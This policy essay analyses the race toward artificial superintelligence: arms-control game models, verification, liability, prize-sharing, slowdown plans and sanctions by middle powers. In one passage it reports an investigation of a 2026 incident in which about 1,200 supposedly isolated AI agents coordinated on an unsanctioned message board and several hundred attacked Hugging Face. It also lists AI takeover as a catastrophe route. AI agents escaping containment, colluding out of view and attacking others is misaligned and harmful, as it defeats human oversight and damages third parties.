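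In the November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland quotes. One reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. The promise to stop still matters because it identifies the belief that would have to change. But Amodei would be judging evidence against his own life's work, and Jervis's research suggests that the evidence would have to be dramatic to change his mind.

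People may also accept more danger when they have a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues fear "Better dead than Red" reasoning in an AI race, and they contrast it with the Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat, when scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Calculations put the chance below that, and the test went ahead. A 10 percent risk of losing control of AI would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The reasoning they fear in an AI race is a forecast, not a report of what any official has said.

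### Who benefits from talk of a race

Some people who talk of a race may not believe in it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in persuading the government that regulation would help China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has written of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

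Warnings about AI can also help a developer's business, since a reputation for caution may make it easier to win customers and the trust of regulators. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay, which describes the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", also reads as a positioning statement by the head of a leading AI company.

People can sincerely hold beliefs that serve their interests. In the 1930s, Jervis writes, the British air force was inclined to believe that Germany was preparing a devastating bombing campaign, because its own existence as a separate service depended on bombing being decisive. Politicians who wanted to appease Hitler accepted the air force's estimates because they made war look too destructive, and their opponents accepted them because they justified rearmament. The false belief could spread without anyone lying, and fear of the bombers restrained Britain far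 more than Germany's deliberate efforts to deter it. Exaggeration can therefore hold a government back as well as drive it on. Inflated fears about AI might slow a race, while inflated fears about China would speed it up.

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of belief than speeches. A government certain that China would dominate the world if it reached ASI first would be reluctant to sell China the means to get there. Yet the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues infer that the US government hasn't consistently acted as though it were in a race. They also don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

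The chip sales are compatible with American confidence in winning the race, but they count against the idea that fear of losing dominates American policy. Officials who were sure of their lead might sell chips because they thought China couldn't catch up, or because they wanted the revenue. Officials who thought that second place meant ruin would hardly risk helping China catch up.

Corporate spending is harder to interpret. Companies have invested enormous sums in AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe several of their efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects" that aim eventually at superintelligence. But the data centres this money funds also run products that people pay for today, so a company could justify much of the investment without expecting superintelligence.

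Even insincere talk of a race can do harm, because foreign governments can't tell that it is insincere. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. A company that tried to avoid regulation by exaggerating China's ambitions could therefore help push China to adopt them.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to ASI. Their sources include a December 2025 *Nature* article about China's plan to lead the world in regulating AI. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that suggests the opposite, whose headline describes China as "starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

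Public behaviour is weak evidence of whether a government is racing, since a government racing in secret would try to hide it. Suppose an American analyst initially sees a 30 percent chance that China is racing, and that China would appear uninterested 60 percent of the time if it were racing and 95 percent of the time if it weren't. Seeing no sign of a race should then lower the analyst's estimate only to about 21 percent. An analyst who started at 80 percent would still be at about 72 percent, and might feel that the facts had confirmed his suspicions.

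In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States win the race to AGI, as a "fast follower" that expects to put the technology to better use. China would then want to spy on American laboratories, and attacking them would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could effectively control and use an AGI owned by a private company.

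A fast follower still hopes to win, but later. This strategy makes sense only if the leader can't turn a head start into a decisive strategic advantage. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an intelligence explosion would give the United States such an advantage, they could no longer safely follow and would have to race, sabotage the American project or seek an agreement. China's restraint may therefore reflect doubts about superintelligence more than a settled preference for caution. American officials might end that restraint if they tried to convince Beijing that superintelligence was near.

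### Whether the warnings of 2026 slowed the race

Tan predicts that lesser disasters won't slow the race, because each competitor will still expect the others to continue. The events of 2026 offer a limited test of this prediction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined the July break-in at Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident showed that a leading developer had failed to contain its own systems, though it was clearly not a catastrophe.

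Washington's response in September fits Tan's prediction well. Trump put the lead over China first. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he warned against losing America's edge and saw no need for panic. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for decisive action to slow development. AsiaOne reports that neither proposed concrete steps, and that even narrow attempts to regulate the industry have failed over the years. The White House did announce an agreement with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Sputnik.

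California went further in November 2026 and sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards"). A lawsuit penalizes one developer, so it might slow that developer even on Tan's assumptions.

Companies responded more strongly than the federal government. Leaders of rival companies had already backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He presented the announcement as a sequel to his September essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

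The six-week delay was a large sacrifice by the industry's standards, since it would use up almost half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A company that cared only about finishing first would be unlikely to accept both the delay and the transfer of researchers.

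But the delay isn't a clear counterexample to Tan. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, so it can't count as a response to the break-in. One of its main purposes was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, which a company intent on winning would also want to do. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

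The political proposals may be more revealing than the delay. Amodei wants legislation, and Mowshowitz lists among his principles a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is much the same as intelligence recursion. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants to slow the pace too. Companies that ask for a limit on everyone might be trying to hold back competitors, but they might also be willing to slow down if others do. Tan's model leaves out developers who would slow down on that condition, because it assumes that the rival will advance regardless.

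The July incident is a weak test in any case because it was so small, and people could take it as support for what they already believed. Those who doubted that developers could control AI had a new example, while those who expected to keep control could point out that investigators had worked out what happened within weeks. Rendall and colleagues see a similar complacency about nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail. A larger disaster might change more minds, or it might convince each government that it had to control the technology first.

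Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions about China from much the same concerns. Amodei argues against a pause partly because an authoritarian state might use the time to build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The talks would also help show whether China is determined to race. He would resume research only if they failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

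## Making restraint more attractive than racing

A threat lowers what an actor expects to get from racing. Diplomacy can raise what the actor expects to get from restraint (r in the earlier inequality) or persuade it that racing is worth less than it thought. Either approach can work on a government that doubts anyone would dare to attack it.

### The race as a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs of people who want to race. They argue that racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They try to show that anyone who accepts these assumptions should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, but they don't defend the assumptions themselves.

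One danger of racing is war, since a rival that understands what ASI could do has reason to attack before the project is finished. A country could avoid this if its rivals hadn't realized that ASI mattered, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the project would probably be too big. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

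A country that avoided war might still lose control of its ASI. Katzke and Futerman think ASI could give one country a decisive advantage only if the ASI improved extremely fast, which is when it would be hardest to control. Even if the United States kept control, the concentration of power at home could end the democracy that winning was supposed to protect.

If both governments see these dangers, each would rather have no ASI at all than build one alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt. They illustrate it with numbers like these, where each entry is what one side gets:

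| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a government should hold back if p is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice however likely the rival was to hold back. These numbers are only illustrative, but in general, the more both sides prefer mutual restraint, the less certain each has to be that the other will hold back.

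### An actor who sees less danger

The threshold is only 11 percent because the payoff for racing alone is set at 2. A government that values racing alone at 9 needs to be 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back, and one that values it at 9.9 needs to be 91 percent sure. Above 10, the government is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

A convinced racer can accept much of Katzke and Futerman's argument and still value racing highly. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so a government may agree that ASI would be decisive and hard to control, yet trust its own engineers to control it. A ruler who expects to own the ASI may welcome the concentration of power. A government that wants to dominate others, not just survive, doesn't fit their assumptions. Their argument is most persuasive to a democracy that wants to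 race only in self-defence and has no special faith in its engineers.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned AI could take over, a small group could misuse AI that obeys it, a rival could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could make society collapse, or competition could lead people to hand over power to AI little by little. Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first, so a government confident that it could do so would still have the other four to worry about. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Cutting the first risk to 1 percent would only lower that to about 19 percent.

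They also argue that racing undermines the research that such confidence rests on. Much AI safety research consists of tests that show when a model has become too dangerous, which are little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then show how their arguments change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. At first, a side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The dangers of a race reduce the 2 to 1. Doubts about whether the winner could really dominate the loser, who might steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres, reduce the 4 to 3. They also raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly because of the benefits of cooperation.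 The result is a trust dilemma, in which a side has reason to hold back if it is more than one-third sure that the other will too. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

The first change alone leaves the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Convincing a government that a two-sided race would be terrible isn't enough, because it may still hope to race alone. But the last change can influence even a government that rejects the second. If it still thinks racing alone is worth 4 but comes to think mutual restraint is worth 5, it will hold back once it is 50 percent sure that its rival will too. Good enough terms can restrain an actor that still believes it would win, though not one that values winning more than anything an agreement could offer.

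Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a government should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a government that races on this assumption may make it true by convincing its rival that restraint is hopeless.

### What inspectors would have to show

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much assurance a confident government would need. The United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Holding back would be the better choice if something reduced China's chance to below 10 percent. But if the United States saw only a 1 percent chance of losing control, China's chance would have to be below 1 percent.

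Inspections could provide some of this assurance. Suppose inspectors never raise a false alarm but sometimes miss a secret project. They would have to find 56 percent of secret projects for a clean report to reduce the American estimate from 20 to 10 percent, and 96 percent for it to reduce the estimate to 1 percent. A 96 percent detection rate may not be achievable, but inspections would also make cheating less tempting and so lower the initial 20 percent.

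States have often rejected inspections because they reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman take this explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes secrets that an enemy could use. In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control is easiest when inspectors can readily tell military from civilian uses of a technology and the technology isn't spread throughout the armed forces and the economy.

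Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify limits on a superintelligence project without examining a government's military computers, but could not do this for AI in general. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a government could keep these separate from its military computers. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could supply further evidence.

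In 2024 it was easier to believe that an agreement not to build ASI could be verified. Companies now sell AI coding agents that also help build the next generation of AI, so inspectors would struggle to distinguish an ASI project from an ordinary software business. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less hardware. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop ASI on widely available hardware. If they are right, an agreement that relied on counting data centres would eventually stop working.

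Inspectors would also have to show how quickly a government could build ASI if it left the agreement. If it could finish two months after expelling them, a clean report would reassure its rival about only the next two months. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that good monitoring would ease a race while both sides were far from AGI but could make the final stage worse. A government that learned its rival was about to win might deploy its own unsafe system in self-defence. Tan concludes that inspections should come with an agreement to share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening.

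### Sharing the prize and paying for the damage

In Tan's model, deploying AGI costs I, it turns out to be safe with probability π, and a failure costs each player D. With I at 1, π at 0.5 and D at 10, a player deploys once AGI is worth 2. But the catastrophe would hit both players, so deployment benefits them as a pair only when AGI is worth more than

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

which is 22. Tan looks for ways to raise the players' threshold from 2 to 22.

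One way is to give the follower a share of the prize, S. The threshold is I / ((1 − 2S)π), so it rises as the shares become more equal, and Tan finds that it reaches the right level when

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

This share is about 45 percent in the example, and 49.5 percent if D is 100. A smaller share has surprisingly little effect. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the threshold only from 2 to 4, because the leader still gets three times as much. If the two split the prize equally, neither gains by being first.

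Tan's other remedy is to make the developer liable for deploying an unsafe AGI. If the winner takes everything and the developer expects to pay P when its AGI is unsafe, the threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π)P) / π

This reaches 22 when P is 20, or twice D. The developer's own loss of D cancels out, so the liability has to replace that missing incentive and also account for the harm to the rival. In a world of many countries, the total harm would be larger.

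A court can't collect damages after human extinction, so Tan wants developers to put up the money beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer would lose this money if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This rule differs slightly from his formula, in which the developer pays only if the AGI is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 10 would deter an uncertified deployment as much as a liability of 20 that the developer had a 50% chance of having to pay.

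No one could raise even the smaller sum if D meant the end of civilisation, and Tan accepts that no company or government could post the full amount. He thinks liability would work best against smaller disasters, such as a failure of critical infrastructure, and that a partial deposit would still help. In the example, a liability of 2 raises the threshold from 2 to 4.

Tan assumes that a regulator exists. Washington could impose liability on American companies and Beijing could impose it on Chinese ones, but neither is likely to burden only its own companies if it fears losing the race. No authority has power over both governments. They could each deposit money in a third country, but as Tan points out, a leader might rationally give up a large deposit for total dominance.

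### Promises that a winner could break

Sharing the prize is harder to enforce than liability. Tan assumes that the winner could completely dominate the loser, yet relies on the winner to hand over nearly half of what it has won. If both sides think there is only a 50 percent chance that the winner would keep its promise, a 45 percent share is worth about 23 percent, and the threshold falls from 22 to less than 4.

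Katzke and Futerman don't think a promise can solve this. A government that breaks a public promise loses some credibility, but they doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. A winner too powerful to resist would hardly need credibility. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help countries make binding commitments, but each side would first have to trust the AGI.

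An agreement is more believable if it takes effect while both sides can still punish a breach. The two governments could share ownership of the most advanced hardware, or divide the benefits of AI as they arrive instead of waiting for someone to win. Neither would then depend on the goodwill of a future superpower. This protection lasts only as long as neither side can gain a decisive advantage in secret, so sharing and verification depend on each other.

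A promise to share wealth may also do little to reassure a government that fears conquest or overthrow. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes on developing AGI through an international project, recommends that countries outside the project receive credible reassurances about their sovereignty as well as major benefits. One of the notes warns that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The more likely that outcome is, the harder it would be to make such reassurances credible.

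### Safety research that helps a rival

Some cooperation doesn't require either side to trust the other. Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety, which they think could succeed even if attempts to restrict ASI fail. This research would make whoever built ASI first more likely to know how to align it. They suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

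A country could also share its safety research with its rivals. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of ASI either, so Rendall and colleagues think each has a reason to share any solution it finds, and the others would probably adopt it. One careful country could then make everyone safer, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

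Tan's model suggests that sharing would also affect the race, in two opposite ways. In the earlier example, D is 10 and the two developers have 60 and 50 percent chances of building a safe AGI. The safer one would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from going first. If it shares its methods and both reach 60 percent, it no longer has this motive, and its threshold for deploying rises from 0 to about 1.7. But the rival's threshold falls from 4 to about 1.7, because the rival can expect more from its own AGI and has less reason to leave the job to someone safer. Sharing helps the world if the rival was going to deploy anyway, but could harm it if the rival was holding back because it knew its methods were poor.

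Offering better tools for managing artificial superintelligence (ASI) is one of the few measures that could help with an actor convinced it can win the race. The actor wouldn't have to stop, or even admit that it might lose control. A government that is sure it can manage ASI may still accept tools that help it do so better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose several other projects that rivals could pursue separately, including ways to prevent severe misuse of AI and to help societies adapt to it. If one failed, the others could continue. For agreements that limit AI development itself, they think governments would need strong enforcement as well as verification, with severe economic sanctions as the obvious starting point. Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would rarely be necessary, because rational governments would comply for fear of starting a race. This is plausible for governments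 that have that fear, but those governments need enforcement least.

### How negotiated slowdowns treat a party that refuses

Several recent proposals would slow AI development by agreement. They differ in what they offer countries that join and in what would happen to countries that stay out.

Forethought's series proposes a project led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and other members would have a real say in only a few decisions, which should make the plan more acceptable to Washington. Countries that didn't join would still share widely in the benefits, without taking on any obligations. That could reassure a country that feared being left with nothing, but it gives a country with its own ASI project no reason to stop.

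Another note in the series, *Idea* (MacAskill, 2026), proposes a convention that would meet only once AI had reached a defined level of ability. Technical benchmarks and a panel of experts would determine when that had happened. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and invite other countries to negotiate treaties on the problems of an intelligence explosion. Only countries that also paused, and could prove it, could send delegates.

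A country that refused to pause for a month would lose its seat in talks on matters such as who may claim resources in space. This would penalize the country without threatening it, and could sway one that expected to come second. A country that expected to win would have less to fear, since it could ignore whatever the delegates decided and would gain a month on everyone who paused. Forethought concedes that it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice. But the United States could pause for a month and stay ahead if its lead over China is as long as Amodei thinks, and a month is long enough to find out which countries are willing to stop.

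The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that still allows research on aligning and controlling AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project wants all major powers to join and the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries advancing towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

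Plan A offers a great deal in return for restraint. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, argues that the world economy might double every year even during the slowdown, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A government that believed this would expect to give up far less than the word "slowdown" suggests. The plan would also make AI research public to prevent companies from hiding dangerous breakthroughs and governments from secretly training models to be loyal to them.

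The plan deters cheating by having each side put its newest computers where the other could reach them, rather than by relying on promises. A government that broke the deal would risk losing the hardware it needed to win. Of these plans, this one best addresses the problem that a winner can't be held to its word, because the penalty would come before the victory. But the penalty only affects governments that join, and one convinced it could win the race might refuse because joining would put its hardware at risk.

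If China or the United States refused to sign, the main consequence would be that the race continued, though perhaps at the slower pace that Lifland recommends. That is a serious penalty for a government in a trust dilemma, which wants mutual restraint more than anything else, but no penalty for one that expects to win and control the result. Plan A could still distinguish the two, because a government that turned down an offer of rapid growth and a verified slowdown by its rival would reveal a good deal about its intentions.

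The AI Futures Project considers its plan plausible enough to aim for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the political will for its proposed treaty doesn't yet exist.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these plans would require. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, China, Google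 and Meta did not sign.

Shared alerts could still be useful, because a developer that thinks control is easy might learn from a rival's failures, particularly if the rival has more experience. This is the sort of evidence most likely to change its mind. But incident reports can't show that nobody is building ASI. The signatories also offer no benefits to the governments that stayed out and impose no penalties on them, and those governments include the two whose restraint matters most. The channel for discussing AI incidents that the White House announced in September does include China, but it commits neither side to slow down.

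On November 23, two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year", November 2026). If they met his deadline, the framework would exist by late 2027, more than two years before superintelligence arrives in the AI Futures Project's scenario without a slowdown. Independent overseers could provide some of the assurance that a trust dilemma calls for if the United States and China let them in. Guterres can't compel either country to do so, and each can veto any UN Security Council attempt to enforce the framework.

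## Sanctions by a coalition of smaller powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, proposes a treaty through which smaller countries would use trade to pressure countries, including the United States and China, not to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI). The treaty could take effect without either superpower joining. Members would stop selling AI hardware to countries outside it, and would cut off more and more trade with any country that kept moving towards ASI.

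The plan is designed for middle powers, states that have substantial economic or military weight but can't compete at the frontier of AI. Brookings, an American think tank, expects capital spending by five American technology companies to exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. No coalition of middle powers could come close to matching that.

### Betting on a patron

A middle power that can't win the race can ally itself with a superpower and hope that its patron wins. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, calls this the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to build ASI first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rivals and then respect its ally's sovereignty, though nothing could force it to. Suppose the patron has a 60 percent chance of finishing first. Assuming each earlier step succeeds,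 it has an 80 percent chance of keeping control, an 80 percent chance of avoiding war and a 70 percent chance of respecting its ally's sovereignty. The wager would then succeed only 27 percent of the time, and the ally can do little to improve the odds.

Some allies get better terms than the word "vassal" suggests. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls the United Arab Emirates "a valued partner, not a vassal state". It says the country used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to win privileged access to American AI, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. But the Emirates can bargain because American companies currently want foreign money and electricity, and a government with a decisive strategic advantage might not want either. Gideon Rachman warns in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller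 nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make their position worse.

A few middle powers have some leverage individually. Those with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers the credibility of such a threat very doubtful, because the redline would be unclear and there would be no smaller steps to take before a nuclear strike. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers' AI programmes by withholding chips or the means to make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A treaty could combine these kinds of leverage and let its members threaten something less extreme than a nuclear strike.

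### Penalties agreed in advance

The treaty would enter into force once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, signing would place little burden on a country and would show others that it was willing to take part. The trade restrictions would begin only when the group was big enough for them to hurt the targeted countries.

From then on, members would ban exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. A superpower outside the treaty would lose customers as well as suppliers. The paper cites arms control agreements as precedents, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does bar members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it. But the United States and Russia both supported that convention, whereas the new treaty would start without the strongest powers and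 pressure them.

Non-members would face heavier penalties if they crossed redlines in AI research. The treaty would set a penalty for each redline, rising from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence. All members would impose each penalty together, so that no single country had to provoke a superpower on its own.

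Hendrycks and Khoja think an ambiguous threshold can be enough to deter a rival, but a coalition has a greater need for precise ones. Dozens of governments could argue for months over whether a rival's latest project was dangerous enough to justify an embargo. Precise thresholds would shorten the argument, but a superpower would also know exactly how far it could go without facing an embargo.

A superpower could end the penalties by joining a verification system, and the paper points to the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI. Their draft would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI, much as governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues note that detecting secret violations doesn't prevent open ones, so they rely on nonproliferation and enforcement for those. The middle powers' sanctions would be one way to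 respond to open refusal. But until a superpower joined, the coalition would have no inspectors there, so its members would have to rely on intelligence reports to agree that a redline had been crossed.

### Europe, India and the chipmakers

No such coalition exists, but it isn't hard to find countries that together would be large enough. One possible core is the European Union and the CPTPP, a trade pact that includes Japan, Canada and Britain. ECAEF, a research foundation, puts the CPTPP's share of global GDP at 15 percent. The other figures in the table are rough estimates.

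| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% |
| CPTPP countries | 15% | 7% |
| South Korea and Taiwan | 2% | 1% |
| India | 4% | 18% |
| All of them | 39% | 31% |

The EU and the CPTPP countries have a third of the world's GDP but only 12 percent of its people, so they couldn't bring the treaty into force by themselves. The EU and India could, with 22 percent of GDP and 23 percent of the population. If India stayed out, the others would need several populous countries to replace it, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

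Some of these countries are already moving closer together. Chatham House considers talks between the EU and the CPTPP the quickest way to create a "third pole" in the world economy, and the Cato Institute points to a new trade agreement between the EU and India. These ties might make a treaty easier to negotiate. But governments formed these ties to increase trade, and the treaty would require them to give up some trade.

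A coalition's power over AI also depends on chips, which the two thresholds don't measure. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory the chips need. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea together have less than 4 percent of the world's GDP and about 1 percent of its people. They have most of the leverage over chips but couldn't come close to activating the treaty. The EU and India could activate it, but without Taiwan they could only withhold machines and servicing, while TSMC's existing factories kept supplying Nvidia.

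Even if all the chipmaking countries joined, they could cut off only new supplies. Suppose a superpower has 100 units of computing power and expects to add another 100 next year. If the coalition blocked 90 percent of the new chips, the superpower would have 110 units instead of 200. That would be a serious obstacle if ASI needed 150 units, but hardly any obstacle if it needed 105. A ban would be most effective before the superpowers had stockpiled enough hardware or built their own factories.

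A ban would also affect the two superpowers differently. China already can't buy ASML's most advanced machines and has spent years building up its own chip industry, while American companies depend heavily on Taiwan. American officials might conclude that a ban on both countries would mainly help China catch up. So far, the chipmaking countries have used their leverage to support Washington. ECFR's *The power of control* describes how the Netherlands and Japan made a deal with the United States in January 2023 on chipmaking exports to China, without calling it an agreement.

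### When joining might pay

As the coalition grew, a country outside it would have fewer trading partners. The paper suggests that this might eventually change the superpowers' calculations, because each could severely weaken the other by joining.

Suppose all the countries in the table imposed a full embargo on both superpowers. The United States has about 26 percent of the world's GDP, and the embargo would cut it off from 39 of the remaining 74 points, or roughly half. If China, with its 17 percent, then joined the embargo, the United States would be cut off from about three-quarters of the world economy outside its borders. China would face much the same choice, since the share closed to it would rise from 47 to 78 percent if the United States joined first. GDP is a crude stand-in for trade, but the example shows how the first superpower to join could recover most of its markets and leave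 its rival cut off from most of the world economy.

A superpower that expected to lose the race would have a strong reason to join, since it could handicap the leader by giving up only a prize it didn't expect to win. But it would have to believe that the embargo could stop the leader, because otherwise it would be abandoning its own project for nothing. The leader would have much less reason to join, because it would be giving up a race it thought it was winning.

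### A government that can wait out the sanctions

The paper admits that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that thought ASI was within reach. Such a government might accept enormous losses for a few years in return for a chance of total victory.

Adding the harm from sanctions to the earlier inequality shows that they deter a government less the sooner it expects to build ASI. Sanctions harm the government every year its project continues, whereas successful sabotage would end the project. Suppose the government values racing at 0.6 and restraint at 0.2, and sanctions take away 0.1 a year until it builds ASI and can ignore them. If it expects to need five years, it will lose 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it would gain by racing, so it stops. If it expects to need two years, it will lose only 0.2 and will carry on. A government confident enough to value racing at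 0.9 would carry on unless it expected to need more than seven years.

A chip ban could make the other sanctions more effective by lengthening the wait for ASI. If ASI were five years away instead of two, the government that valued racing at 0.6 would have reason to stop, provided it believed in the delay. A government inclined to overconfidence might trust its engineers to find a way around the shortage. It could also buy as many chips as possible before the treaty took effect, since the 20 percent thresholds would let it watch the signatures accumulate.

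When a critic raised the problem of timing online, one of the plan's authors agreed that the concern was reasonable but argued that harsh economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes, giving middle powers time to get more serious about military deterrence. This may be true, but it means that sanctions would work best on a government that didn't yet think ASI was close, and would mainly buy time against one that did.

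### Picking off members one at a time

The same critic objected that Washington could pressure members individually. Imposing a penalty jointly spreads the responsibility among them, but the superpower still chooses which of them to retaliate against.

Suppose ten equal countries each value the treaty at 8, and a superpower can do 50 worth of damage. If it spreads the damage evenly, each member loses 5 and has reason to stay. But if it threatens one member with all 50 and offers to spare it if it leaves, that member will leave unless the others promise it at least 42 in compensation. Each of the other nine would pay a little under 5, which is less than the treaty is worth to them. They would have to organise the payments quickly, though, and the threatened country would have to trust them to keep paying.

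The members of a real coalition would be far from equal. Taiwan has less than 1 percent of the world's GDP, but the coalition would lose most of its control over chip production if Taiwan left. Taiwan also counts on American help against a Chinese attack, and no payment from the EU or India could replace that help.

The United States is already willing to make countries choose sides over AI. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter warning 35 countries that they couldn't also join China's rival AI framework. The countries had signed either Pax Silica, an American-led technology pact, or a related statement on AI. Washington would presumably respond more harshly to a treaty that sanctioned the United States itself.

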